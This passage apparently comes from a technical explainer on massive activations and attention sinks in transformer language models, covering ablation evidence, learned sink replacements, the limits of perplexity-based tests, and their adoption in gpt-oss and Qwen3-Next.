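Zeroing massive activations tests a finished network, whose later layers learned their queries, keys and values with those activations present. Training a new model tests whether a different set of weights could work without them. LLaMA-2 can depend completely on massive activations that a differently built model never develops. Similarly, BERT lost far more performance when Kovaleva and colleagues removed its outlier dimensions after fine-tuning than when they removed them before.

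A model trained with a replacement for massive activations can become as dependent on it as other models are on massive activations. Gu and colleagues report that removing a learned sink token or learned biases from a trained model significantly reduced performance, and that the sink did not return to the first token.

The evidence that models can do without massive activations covers only what the researchers measured. The 7-billion-parameter comparisons rely on perplexity, which can miss a serious loss of ability. In hybrid models with linear attention, setting massive activations to zero ruined retrieval of details but raised perplexity only modestly. The GPT-2 with explicit biases fell behind on HellaSwag. Tests of long-text retrieval would show whether models trained without massive activations also have trouble retrieving details.

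### Adoption in released models

Both kinds of replacement have reached released models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, gives each head a learned number $b$ in the denominator of its softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l\le i} e^{s_l}}.$$

This is the learned key with a value of zero, simplified so that its score no longer depends on the query. The gate is now $\sigma(\ln\sum_l e^{s_l} - b)$, which still rises and falls with the scores of the text. Setting $b$ to zero gives "softmax-off-by-one", which Evan Miller proposed in 2023. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier tests found that Miller's version weakens the sink on the first token, although sinks can then appear on other early tokens.

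Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, instead uses the output gates of Qiu and colleagues in its softmax attention layers.

Weaker attention sinks on ordinary tokens don't guarantee small activations. LLaMA-1B still had an activation of 1,512 when every head was given a learned key and value. Massive activations also remain common in recent releases, such as the public hybrid models that Su, Sun and colleagues examined in 2026.
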